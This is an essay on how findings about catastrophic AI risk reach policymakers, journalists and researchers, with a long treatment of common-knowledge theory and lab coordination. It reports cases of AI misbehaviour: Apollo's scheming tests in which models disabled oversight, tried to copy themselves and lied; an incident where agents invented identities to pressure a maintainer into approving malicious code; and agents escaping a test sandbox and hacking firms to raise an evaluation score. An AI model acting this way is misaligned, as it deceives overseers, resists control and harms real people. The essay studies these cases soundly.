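# Communicating research on catastrophic AI risk: audiences, publication and common knowledge

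## Who produces findings on AI risk and how they reach others

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. For most of the time since then it rested on argument, but in the last few years it has also come to rest on evidence. Companies, testing organisations, governments and universities now produce findings, which are test results, forecasts and incident reports that bear on how a catastrophe might happen and how likely it is. Whoever holds a finding has to decide whom to tell, in what form and how publicly.

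### The risks in question

The research concerns general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then carry out many kinds of task, such as writing text or software. Models gain these abilities through training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numerical values inside the model until its outputs improve, rather than through line-by-line programming. Developers cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour, and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They learn what a model can do largely by testing it, so the field relies heavily on test results. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through many steps with little supervision.

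Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do large-scale harm, for example to make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds competitive races between companies or states, and accidents inside the organisations that build AI. Both are dangerous partly because they make misuse or loss of control more likely.

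The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for misuse: several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

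### Producers and what each can see

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have the most information about them. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. They also work with systems more capable than anything the public can use. Much of this information stays inside the company, often for ordinary commercial reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had inserted a "rogue" persona into a summary intended for a later instance of the model (IBTimes UK, *Unreleased OpenAI Model Developed Rogue 'Persona'*, 2026). Outsiders had little chance of discovering this on their own. Labs publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several jurisdictions have begun to require some disclosure, but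 labs still largely decide what else to publish.

Evaluators, such as Apollo Research and METR, are organisations that test other developers' models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They can compare models across companies. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argued that agents' tendency to take unauthorised routes to a goal may be a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training, because it appears in models from several developers. Evaluators usually see less of any one model than its developer does. Apollo's researchers, for example, did not have the files that make up the models they tested in the 2024 experiments described below.

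Some governments have set up their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a trusted testing partner of the labs, so it can switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. It can then measure the model's full capabilities, which may be well beyond what an ordinary customer can get from it. AISI also funds the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems that lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control. The observatory counted over 300 such incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The count also depends on how many people use agents and how many of them report trouble, so one month's rise is weak evidence that the models are behaving worse.

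University researchers are more independent but have much less access to leading models. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which nearly all of them cannot afford. They can study open-weight models, whose developers have published the internal values, and they can work from public records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort reports from a public incident database into standard categories, and describes a pilot that tested how well eight such models matched expert reviewers. Academics also do much of the work of synthesising evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, with an advisory panel drawn from over 30 countries and international organisations. But work on that scale is slow. The report came out in February 2026, covers evidence published before December 2025, and describes AI agents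 that were out of date by the summer.

Forecasting groups collect people's estimates of what will happen, which no test of an existing system can provide. They have no special access to any model. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute, developed the capability forecasts that Bengio and colleagues used.

Campaign groups mostly pass on what others have found, but they know the audience at first hand. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI, has commissioned polls of the UK public and sends its staff to talk to legislators. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez, gives an unusually detailed account of how much lawmakers know when they first hear about AI risk.

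### Audiences and what each can do

Policymakers can turn a finding into a law, a budget or a question to a minister, but they rarely have anyone to read the paper for them. In the UK, a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. These are an advocate's impressions, and the people who agreed to meet her were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. But her meetings ended in May 2025, and lawmakers have had plenty of reason to learn about AI since.

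Even with better staffing, policymakers would still face a timing problem, because models improve from month to month while a major law usually takes years. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A single finding seldom settles this, but it can change whether acting early or waiting looks worse.

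Journalists can bring a finding to people who would never open a technical paper, including policymakers, who tend to treat press attention as a sign of what voters care about. Reporters depend heavily on the people who produce findings for material. In reply to a forum question from Kajus (2025), *What is the theory of change behind writing papers about AI safety?*, Esben Kran observed that a paper gives journalists a source they can cite for a statement about AI, and that new facts of this kind rarely originate in the media. A reporter may have only a few hours to understand an experiment that took months to run. Some reporters cover AI full time, and others cover it along with the rest of technology.

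Researchers are best placed to check a finding. They can rerun a test, show that the finding breaks when someone rewords the prompt, or build a remedy. In an answer to Kajus, Kran estimates that tens of thousands of career machine-learning researchers could help. Most have the training but lack access to the models or a reason to work outside their own specialism. A document that suits them will lose nearly everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues, who usually write for other AI researchers, said in a footnote to their overview that they had used stories, imagery and a simplified style to reach a wide audience.

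### One finding, from a paper to Parliament

On 5 December 2024 Apollo Research released *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Meinke and colleagues. "Scheming" here means that a model hides its abilities or aims from people while it pursues a goal. The researchers gave leading models a goal, usually with an instruction to achieve it at all costs, and then let them find documents showing that their developers wanted something else or planned to replace them. In a minority of runs the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, tried to copy themselves to another server, or gave false accounts of what they had done.

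How worrying this was depended heavily on the details. According to TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception*, models attempted the copying in between 0.3% and 10% of runs, depending on the model, and the file they copied was a stand-in. Some models also behaved deceptively in about 1% of cases when they were not told to pursue the goal above everything else. Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic. Among outside experts, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the results the closest thing he had seen to a smoking gun. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, warned that results of this kind are fragile and can shift with small changes to the prompt. In his experience they are "often wrong by 50%" but not usually by 90%.

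OpenAI included Apollo's results for its new model in the o1 system card, and reporters covered them at once. Transformer, a specialist publication on AI, reported in *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* that o1 had tried to deactivate its oversight in 5% of cases and to copy itself in 2%. On 6 December the article's author added a long correction and apologised for having left out the context. Both figures came from runs in which the prompt told o1 to pursue its goal at all costs. Without that prompt, o1 never tried to copy itself, and it tried to disable oversight less than 1% of the time.

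The same day, The Times ran the story as "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". Bowkett's Daily Mail article, *‘Scheming’ ChatGPT AI bot tried to stop itself being shut down*, did quote the instruction to the model and Apollo's view that the model's abilities appeared insufficient for a catastrophe. But it didn't say how often the model had tried to escape, so a reader could easily have mistaken a rare event for the norm. By 10 December the finding had reached advocates. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Is Lying to Us About How Powerful It Is* (2024) described several models as "purposely lying to their creators".

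The finding then reached the UK's legislatures. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. A little over a third were from the Commons, a similar share from the Lords, and the rest from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She recommends Apollo's paper as empirical evidence for loss of control, along with a video in which Apollo explains the main results in under two minutes. She often cited the Times article to show that the research mattered. She usually brought recent press articles to her meetings, and more often than not the parliamentarian asked to keep them.

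García Martínez advises against mentioning scheming before a listener has some idea of how AI systems work, because people tend to assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. She had about 45 minutes per briefing to give this background and cover extinction risk, polling and regulation. It is unclear from her account how much the Apollo result itself affected anyone's view. One in three of the lawmakers went on to support ControlAI's campaign, but they had also seen a list of Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed a warning about extinction.

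Later evidence partly answers the complaint that the scenarios in Apollo's experiment were contrived. In July 2026 AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge when, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case an agent researched the people who maintained a public software project, invented identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and its targets were real, unlike Apollo's fake company memos and servers.

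People still disagree about what such behaviour means, even in this new setting. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and its staff could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Readers of the first Apollo stories made a similar objection about the "at all costs" prompt. The objection is weaker for the 2026 incident, because in some runs the agent went outside its task even though it had what it needed to finish it as intended.

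García Martínez describes ControlAI's aim as building common knowledge of AI risks, a state in which people know about a risk and also know that others know. A private briefing may not produce this. A member of Parliament who is given a Times article at a briefing learns something about AI and can guess that many other people saw the article, but can't tell which colleagues have had the same briefing or what they thought of it. A researcher can rerun Apollo's tests and a software maintainer can reject suspicious code regardless of what anyone else has heard, but a lawmaker who needs a majority depends on colleagues. When is it enough to tell each person about a risk, and when must people also know that the others have heard?

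## Common knowledge and what it is not

Telling people about a risk one at a time is enough when each of them can act on the facts alone. A lawmaker deciding whether to use a chatbot for confidential work only needs to know what the chatbot does with her data. If she is deciding whether to call for a new law on AI, she also has to guess what her colleagues will do, and they have to guess what she will do. Philosophers and economists have developed precise terms for such situations, most of them since the 1960s.

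### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who arrive at a class, each knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Then a student says aloud that the instructor told him so. The fact is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

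In the standard definition, E(A) means "everyone in the group knows A". A is mutual knowledge if E(A) is true, and common knowledge if E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and so on are all true. Since nobody can know something false, anything that is common knowledge in this sense is also true.

An old puzzle about muddy faces shows that the upper levels can change what people do. In the encyclopedia's version, some diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and that he will ring a bell over and over until the messy diners have wiped their faces.

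Suppose Ann and Bob are the messy ones. Both already know that someone is messy, because they can see each other. But Ann can't be sure that Bob knows it, because if her own face is clean, he sees only clean faces. The announcement removes that doubt. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann now reasons that if her face were clean, Bob would have realised that the cook meant him. He did nothing, so she must be messy too. Bob reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring they both reach for a napkin.

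With three messy diners it takes three rings, and with k messy diners it takes k. In the three-person case, everyone knows before the announcement that everyone knows someone is messy. The announcement still matters because, without it, no diner can be sure that the others know this, and no number of rings would let the diners work out that they are messy. The puzzle assumes that the diners reason perfectly and trust each other to do so, and one slow diner would spoil the inference for everyone.

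### Where common knowledge comes from

Nobody can check infinitely many levels one by one. The philosopher David Lewis avoided this problem in his 1969 book *Convention* by starting from a public state of affairs, such as an announcement that everyone hears. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out his definition. A proposition is common knowledge in a group if there is some state of affairs such that:

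1. Everyone in the group has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds.
2. The state of affairs indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe it holds.
3. The state of affairs indicates to everyone that the proposition is true.

In Lewis's account, a state of affairs "indicates" a proposition to someone if having reason to believe that the state of affairs holds would thereby give them reason to believe the proposition. When a minister reads out the result of an AI test in a full chamber, everyone present has reason to believe that she read it out, everyone can see that the others heard her, and her reading it out is evidence that the test gave that result. These conditions generate the whole hierarchy, but as a hierarchy of reasons to believe, so the account doesn't require anyone to think an infinite number of thoughts.

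The account also requires people to share background information and standards of reasoning, and to have reason to believe that they do. This condition is hard to meet for AI risk. If half the chamber suspects that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to advertise their products, the minister's statement will not indicate the same thing to everyone. It will be common knowledge that she read out the result, but not that the model is dangerous.

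Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge mathematically. The definition groups together, for each person, the possible states of the world that she cannot tell apart. A state is reachable if you can get to it from the actual state in a series of steps, each to a state that someone could not rule out from the one before. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every reachable state. At the barbecue, Ann cannot rule out that only Bob is messy, and if only Bob were messy, he could not rule out that nobody was. So "nobody is messy" is reachable until the cook's announcement eliminates it.

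Some philosophers doubt that people ever reach this standard. Harvey Lederman imagines two people looking at a model sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. Both can plainly see that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But eyesight is inexact, so one viewer cannot rule out that the mast looks 299 cm tall to the other, who in that case could not rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to the first. After 200 such steps the height reaches 100 cm, so even this obvious fact is not common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, reply that the argument does not refute Lewis's version, because a person can have good reason to believe something without ruling out every alternative. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, concedes that ordinary people may never have common knowledge and argues that theories which rely on it describe ideal reasoners. Nobody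 in this dispute denies that information can be public, and a campaign can probably hope for no more than making a fact public.

### Almost common knowledge

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that having only a few levels of the hierarchy can be worth nothing. In the encyclopedia's retelling, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat wherever their favourite chef is cooking. He is at restaurant A with probability 51% and at restaurant B otherwise. Meeting at the right restaurant is worth 2 to each of them. Turning up alone at B costs 4, because of an exorbitant parking fee, and every other outcome is worth 0.

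Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer e-mails Joanna's, which automatically confirms receipt. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is almost certainly at A, and she goes there. If Lizzi has sent an e-mail and heard nothing back, either her e-mail or Joanna's confirmation got lost. The lost e-mail is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can go missing only if the e-mail arrived. So Lizzi thinks it slightly more likely than not that Joanna knows nothing and is going to A. If Lizzi went to B, she would gain 2 slightly less than half the time and lose 4 slightly more than half the time, for an average loss of about 1, so she goes to A. Joanna can work this out, so when she has received one e-mail and no answer to her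 confirmation, she faces the same problem one step later. The same reasoning applies at every step, so both women still go to A after any finite number of confirmations.

Rubinstein himself noted that this clashes with intuition. After 17 messages, most people would surely go to B. Lederman's explanation is that real people don't take each other to be perfectly rational in the game theorist's sense. If Lizzi thinks it likely enough that Joanna will simply go to B, a few messages suffice. *Faulty Communication*, which varies the game, extends the result beyond e-mail and two players to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together, much like a parliament that works through committees and party meetings.

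A better approximation keeps all the levels but weakens the certainty required at each. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives the definition, which goes back to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. An event is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on at every higher level. Common 0.9-belief, for example, allows up to 10% doubt at each level. Requiring this of everyone at each level is stricter than requiring confidence along each chain of the form "I think that you think that I think". Morris constructs cases in which two people are almost always confident along every such chain, yet the event is never common p-belief for any p above one half.

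Real people can attain this version. Paternotte (2011), in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, uses Lewis's account to define common knowledge for people with limited minds, and shows that this definition is equivalent to a probabilistic one. The paper also suggests solving the e-mail game by switching off the confirmations. Suppose Lizzi's single e-mail arrives 99% of the time. Lizzi is then 99% sure that Joanna has read it, and Joanna, once she has read it, knows how sure Lizzi is. Lizzi's expected payoff from going to B is now 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94. One reliable message works better than a long chain of confirmations because nobody expects a reply, so nobody worries when none arrives.

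### Sixty worried lawmakers

Suppose a lawmaker gains 1 by speaking out about AI risk if enough colleagues also speak, loses 3 if too few do, and gets 0 if she stays quiet. If p is the probability that enough colleagues will speak, her expected gain from speaking is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. She should speak only if she thinks p is at least 75%.

Her own view of the risk affects this calculation only through the payoffs. A briefing that convinced her the danger was grave might raise the gain from 1 to 3, and then a 50% chance of support would be enough. Evidence about her colleagues changes p instead. They are making the same calculation, so knowing that they are worried is not enough. She needs to expect them to speak, which depends on what they expect of her and of each other. If it is common 0.75-belief that enough of them are willing to speak given support, they can all reasonably go ahead.

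People also differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or proportion a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins him, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Newspapers would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

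The same reasoning applies to sixty lawmakers who are privately worried about AI, each of whom will speak only if 30 others do. Silence is stable because none of them will speak first. Everyone speaking is also stable, because each lawmaker then has 59 others speaking, more than the 30 she needs. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time as Granovetter, found that several stable outcomes can coexist. Granovetter asked which one a group reaches if it starts with nobody acting, and in this case the lawmakers stay silent.

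If each of the sixty lawmakers then received a private letter about the risk, they would stay silent, because they were already worried and would learn nothing about who else would speak. The silence could well continue even if each letter added that the other 59 were worried, because a lawmaker who read this would still not know whether her colleagues had learned the same about her.

An organiser could break the silence by collecting signatures in confidence, promising to publish nothing until there are 31, and then releasing them all at once. Each signatory would have exactly 30 others with her. With only 30 signatures, each would have 29 others, one too few. The 29 colleagues who had not signed would see 31 speaking and could safely join in. The promise makes it safe to sign, since without it the early signatories might find themselves alone.

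A model by the political scientist Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that whether people act together can depend on what they know about each other's knowledge. Four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part in total. If they are linked in a ring, each knows the thresholds of her two neighbours. Each then knows of three willing people, counting herself, but nobody acts because none of them can tell whether her neighbours also know of three. If the same four links are rearranged so that three of the people are all connected to each other, those three have common knowledge that they are willing, and they revolt.

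Even then, Chwe has to assume that people choose the outcome with the most participation whenever more than one is stable. Common knowledge makes joint action possible but doesn't guarantee it. The sixty lawmakers could all learn at a public meeting that everyone was worried and wanted 30 others to join them, and each could still wait for the others to start. The signed list is stronger because lawmakers who sign it are already speaking up.

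Common knowledge is not always necessary. If thirty of the lawmakers had thresholds running from 0 to 29, the first would speak unprompted, the others would follow one by one, and the remaining thirty would then join. Nobody would need to know anyone else's private views. How much common knowledge matters to a real parliament therefore depends on the spread of its members' thresholds, which outsiders can rarely observe.

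### Things that resemble common knowledge

Public awareness is the number of people who know something, whether or not they know that others know it too. A poll might find that 80% of voters worry about AI while most of those voters think they are in a minority. Once newspapers report the poll, readers learn what other voters think, so measuring awareness can start to turn it into common knowledge.

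Wide publicity doesn't guarantee common knowledge. Suppose a frontier lab publishes a long system card with an alarming test result near the end. Every lawmaker knows the document exists and knows that the others know, but almost nobody has read it. The result is not common knowledge, even though the document's existence is and anyone could look the result up in a minute. A lawmaker who does read it learns something about the model, but can guess that very few others have done the same. A widely watched video can also fail to create common knowledge if each viewer sees it alone and doesn't know who else has seen it.

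Experts can have a consensus without knowing it. If every leading researcher gave the same estimate of the risk in a confidential survey, and the organisers never released the results, the experts would agree, but each might still think she was an outlier. There can also be common knowledge without consensus, since people who follow the field closely all know by now that experts disagree about loss of control, and know that others in the field know it.

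Under certain conditions, common knowledge implies agreement. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. Knowing each other's estimates is not enough. In Aumann's example, two people know each other's estimates, 1/2 and 1/3, and can go on disagreeing because one of them is unsure whether the other knows hers.

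But researchers regularly share a stage, announce very different probabilities of catastrophe and leave without changing their estimates. Aumann recognised that people who respect each other do this. They may start from different priors, or suspect each other of bias. A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so a listener can't tell how far to move. In Aumann's example, someone who knows nothing about a coin and sees it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, but so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. Researchers can therefore have common knowledge of everyone's estimates and still keep disagreeing about the risk.

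Under the hierarchical definition, a false belief can never be common knowledge, however many people share it, but Lewis's definition does not rule this out. Vromen quotes Lewis's later admission that the name "common knowledge" was unfortunate, since what it covers may not be knowledge or even true. Suppose someone had read out Transformer's uncorrected figures for OpenAI's o1 in a parliamentary committee, as evidence of what the model does without prompting. Every member would have believed something false and known that the others believed it too, and they could have coordinated on it just as well as on a fact. A claim can also come to be shared in this way mainly through repetition, which social scientists call an availability cascade. Members of a group cannot tell from within it whether they have common knowledge or a shared mistake, so the fact that a claim is public is not evidence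 that it is true.

### What people are supposed to know

When ControlAI says it wants common knowledge of AI risks, the phrase leaves open what exactly everyone should know. At least three candidates are worth separating:

- Catastrophe from AI is likely.
- Experts fear a catastrophe.
- A particular test gave a particular result.

The test result is the easiest to establish. Other researchers can check it, and someone who thinks talk of extinction is silly can still accept that a model did something in 10 runs out of 122. If a fact is common knowledge, so is everything that follows logically from it, but the likelihood of a catastrophe does not follow logically from any test. Inferring that likelihood from a test result takes judgement about whether the test was realistic and whether later models will behave the same way. People on different sides of the debate would need Lewis's shared standards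 of reasoning to reach the same judgement, and they lack them.

Some prominent experts fear a catastrophe, and they can also make this public easily by signing a statement. Lawmakers who cannot assess a technical paper can at least recognise the names. But an audience can easily hear "experts" as "most experts" or "all experts". It can also be common knowledge both that several famous researchers are worried and that several others are not.

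The claim that catastrophe is likely would matter most if people knew it to be true, but no one can currently know it, because informed people disagree too much. A campaign that persuaded everyone to accept it would produce common belief rather than common knowledge, even though the belief might turn out to be correct. Campaigners could more defensibly aim for common knowledge that the probability is too high to ignore, although people will also disagree about what counts as too high.

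The sixty lawmakers lacked common knowledge of each other's willingness to speak, not any of these things. They were already worried. A signed list supplies that common knowledge even if it contains no new evidence about AI. A new test result may leave it unchanged, unless the result is so striking that each lawmaker can predict how the others will react.

### Silence and private views

All of this assumes that the lawmakers are worried. A parliament might also be quiet because its members have thought about AI and don't regard it as a serious danger.

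Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that the others do not. A familiar example is a lecture that nobody follows. The lecturer asks for questions, no hands go up, and each student wrongly concludes from the silence that everyone else has understood.

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) develops the idea at length. A lawmaker falsifies her preference if she favours strict rules on AI but tells colleagues that she opposes them, so as not to look anti-business. This often produces pluralistic ignorance, because her colleagues believe her. It does not if everyone sees through the pretence but keeps it up for fear of the party leadership.

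In honest disagreement, by contrast, people say what they think and are roughly right about what others think. You can see the differences by comparing a secret ballot with what members say in public and what they guess others think. The numbers below are invented, for a group of sixty.

| Situation | Worried, by secret ballot | Say so in public | Typical guess at how many are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
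| Honest disagreement | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Preference falsification that everyone sees through | 60 | 5 | 60 |

An outsider normally sees only the middle column of numbers, which is the same for the last two rows. A parliament of honest sceptics with five worried members would also produce a 5. Campaigners have an incentive to read silence as hidden agreement, but Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does. His warning applies equally to sceptics who read the silence as a lack of concern.

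An anonymous survey in which members also guessed the result would help distinguish these cases. If it showed pluralistic ignorance, publishing the answers would correct much of it, provided that members read them and expected their colleagues to read them too. Publication would help far less if members already knew their colleagues' views and kept quiet for fear of the leadership. Those members would need protection, or enough colleagues speaking out with them that the leadership could not punish them all.

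## The argument for making common knowledge the goal

Several groups working on AI risk explicitly aim to create common knowledge, but they don't all want people to know the same thing.

### Who states the aim

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and of two lab leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bill Gates and US congressman Ted Lieu also signed.

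The web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for publishing the one-sentence statement. People found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the centre wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. Letting people know who is worried is a much more modest aim than getting them to agree that extinction is likely.

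ControlAI writes on its website that common knowledge about the threat from superintelligent AI, meaning AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, is "essential to prevent it". A reply beneath the group's impact report for 2025, which Andrea (2026) posted, explains the approach as making sure that "people know that other people know about this risk". The group also has a narrower purpose. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that each new name on the list of lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign helps to create common knowledge that lawmakers consider the issue urgent. What the sixty silent lawmakers lacked was much closer to this than to common knowledge of the danger itself.

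In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) want people to know that omnicide involving AI is plausible. They use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They argue that preventing it requires some common knowledge of its plausibility, whether prevention is centralized or left to many separate actors. Even if everyone privately finds the scenarios sensible, they write, being the person who brings them up can feel fantastical or aberrant.

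Their paper answers a question that sceptics often ask, which is how AI could possibly kill everyone. It sorts the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrates them with stories:

- **Nobody.** Robots take over nearly all work and gain legal rights. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so farming disappears and people starve.
- **A state.** Rival countries program their drone fleets to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a line. A small violation sets off counterattacks that no leader can stop without looking weak.
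- **An institution.** Robotics companies end up fighting their own governments, and one of them releases a lethal pathogen after vaccinating its staff.
- **A few individuals.** People get used to committing atrocities in simulated worlds, and some of them start to want the real thing.
- **An AI system.** The intent to kill belongs to the AI itself.

The categories are defined so that every possible omnicide fits at least one, which gives no evidence of how likely any of them is. The stories show at most that a catastrophe is conceivable in some detail. Critch and Tsimerman leave out solutions on purpose, because someone would have to hold any power to prevent omnicide and they did not want to argue about who.

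### Five premises

None of these groups sets out its reasoning as a formal argument. Put together, it looks something like this:

1. Lowering catastrophic risk requires several actors, such as labs, governments or lawmakers, to move together.
2. Each of them holds back unless it expects enough of the others to move.
3. Many of them are already worried, or would be if they saw the evidence, but they don't know how many others are.
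4. Public communication can give them that knowledge.
5. The benefits of doing so exceed the costs.

Conclusion: people who hold findings about catastrophic risk should try to make that risk common knowledge.

The last premise depends on how much harm a disclosure does, for example by helping an attacker, and that varies between findings. The other four are about how people and organisations behave. They could be true of lawmakers but not of labs, so it helps to ask each time whose behaviour is meant.

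### What one actor can do alone

A lot of risk reduction needs no coordination. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A lab can do all of this without its rivals' agreement, and a government can require it of labs in its territory.

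Labs can even slow down alone, at least for a while. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for more voluntary slowdowns and expects them to "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

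The usual reply is that one careful lab can't protect anyone from the others. Suppose that five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 9.6%. Eliminating the risk from one lab lowers the total to about 7.8%, while halving the risk from all five lowers it to 4.9%. These numbers are made up, and a lab with an unusually dangerous model could matter more than the other four combined. But when a lab slows down, customers and investors may also move to whoever keeps going, a problem that safeguards mostly avoid. A lab that slows alone could then reduce the total risk by very little, or raise it if its rivals are more careless.

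Joint action is needed on the pace of development, but much less on safeguards. When a finding shows that a model lacks a particular safeguard, it may be enough for one company to read it.

### Waiting for others, or not wanting to move

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports 1,224 signatories and reproduces the text, which describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

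This is good evidence that people inside the labs think competition holds their companies back. It doesn't show that the companies would slow down if they were confident that their rivals would do the same. Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the argument for common knowledge is much weaker, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting even when it is sure the other will cooperate.

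Two hypothetical labs can each slow down or race. The table shows one lab's payoffs, in invented units, depending on what its rival does. The last two rows differ only in the payoff from racing against a rival that slows down.

| The lab's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | −2 |
| Race, if it cares more about safety than about a lead | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if it cares more about a lead | 4 | 1 |

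A lab that cares more about safety prefers to slow down if its rival does. It should slow down whenever it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will, so better knowledge of its rival's plans could change its decision. A lab that cares more about being ahead is in a prisoner's dilemma. It does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. Telling this lab that everyone else is worried would only make racing look more attractive.

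Outsiders can't observe these payoffs, but they can see the financial incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that labs and policymakers feared losing the lead to China. An executive who sincerely fears AI could still race for reasons like these.

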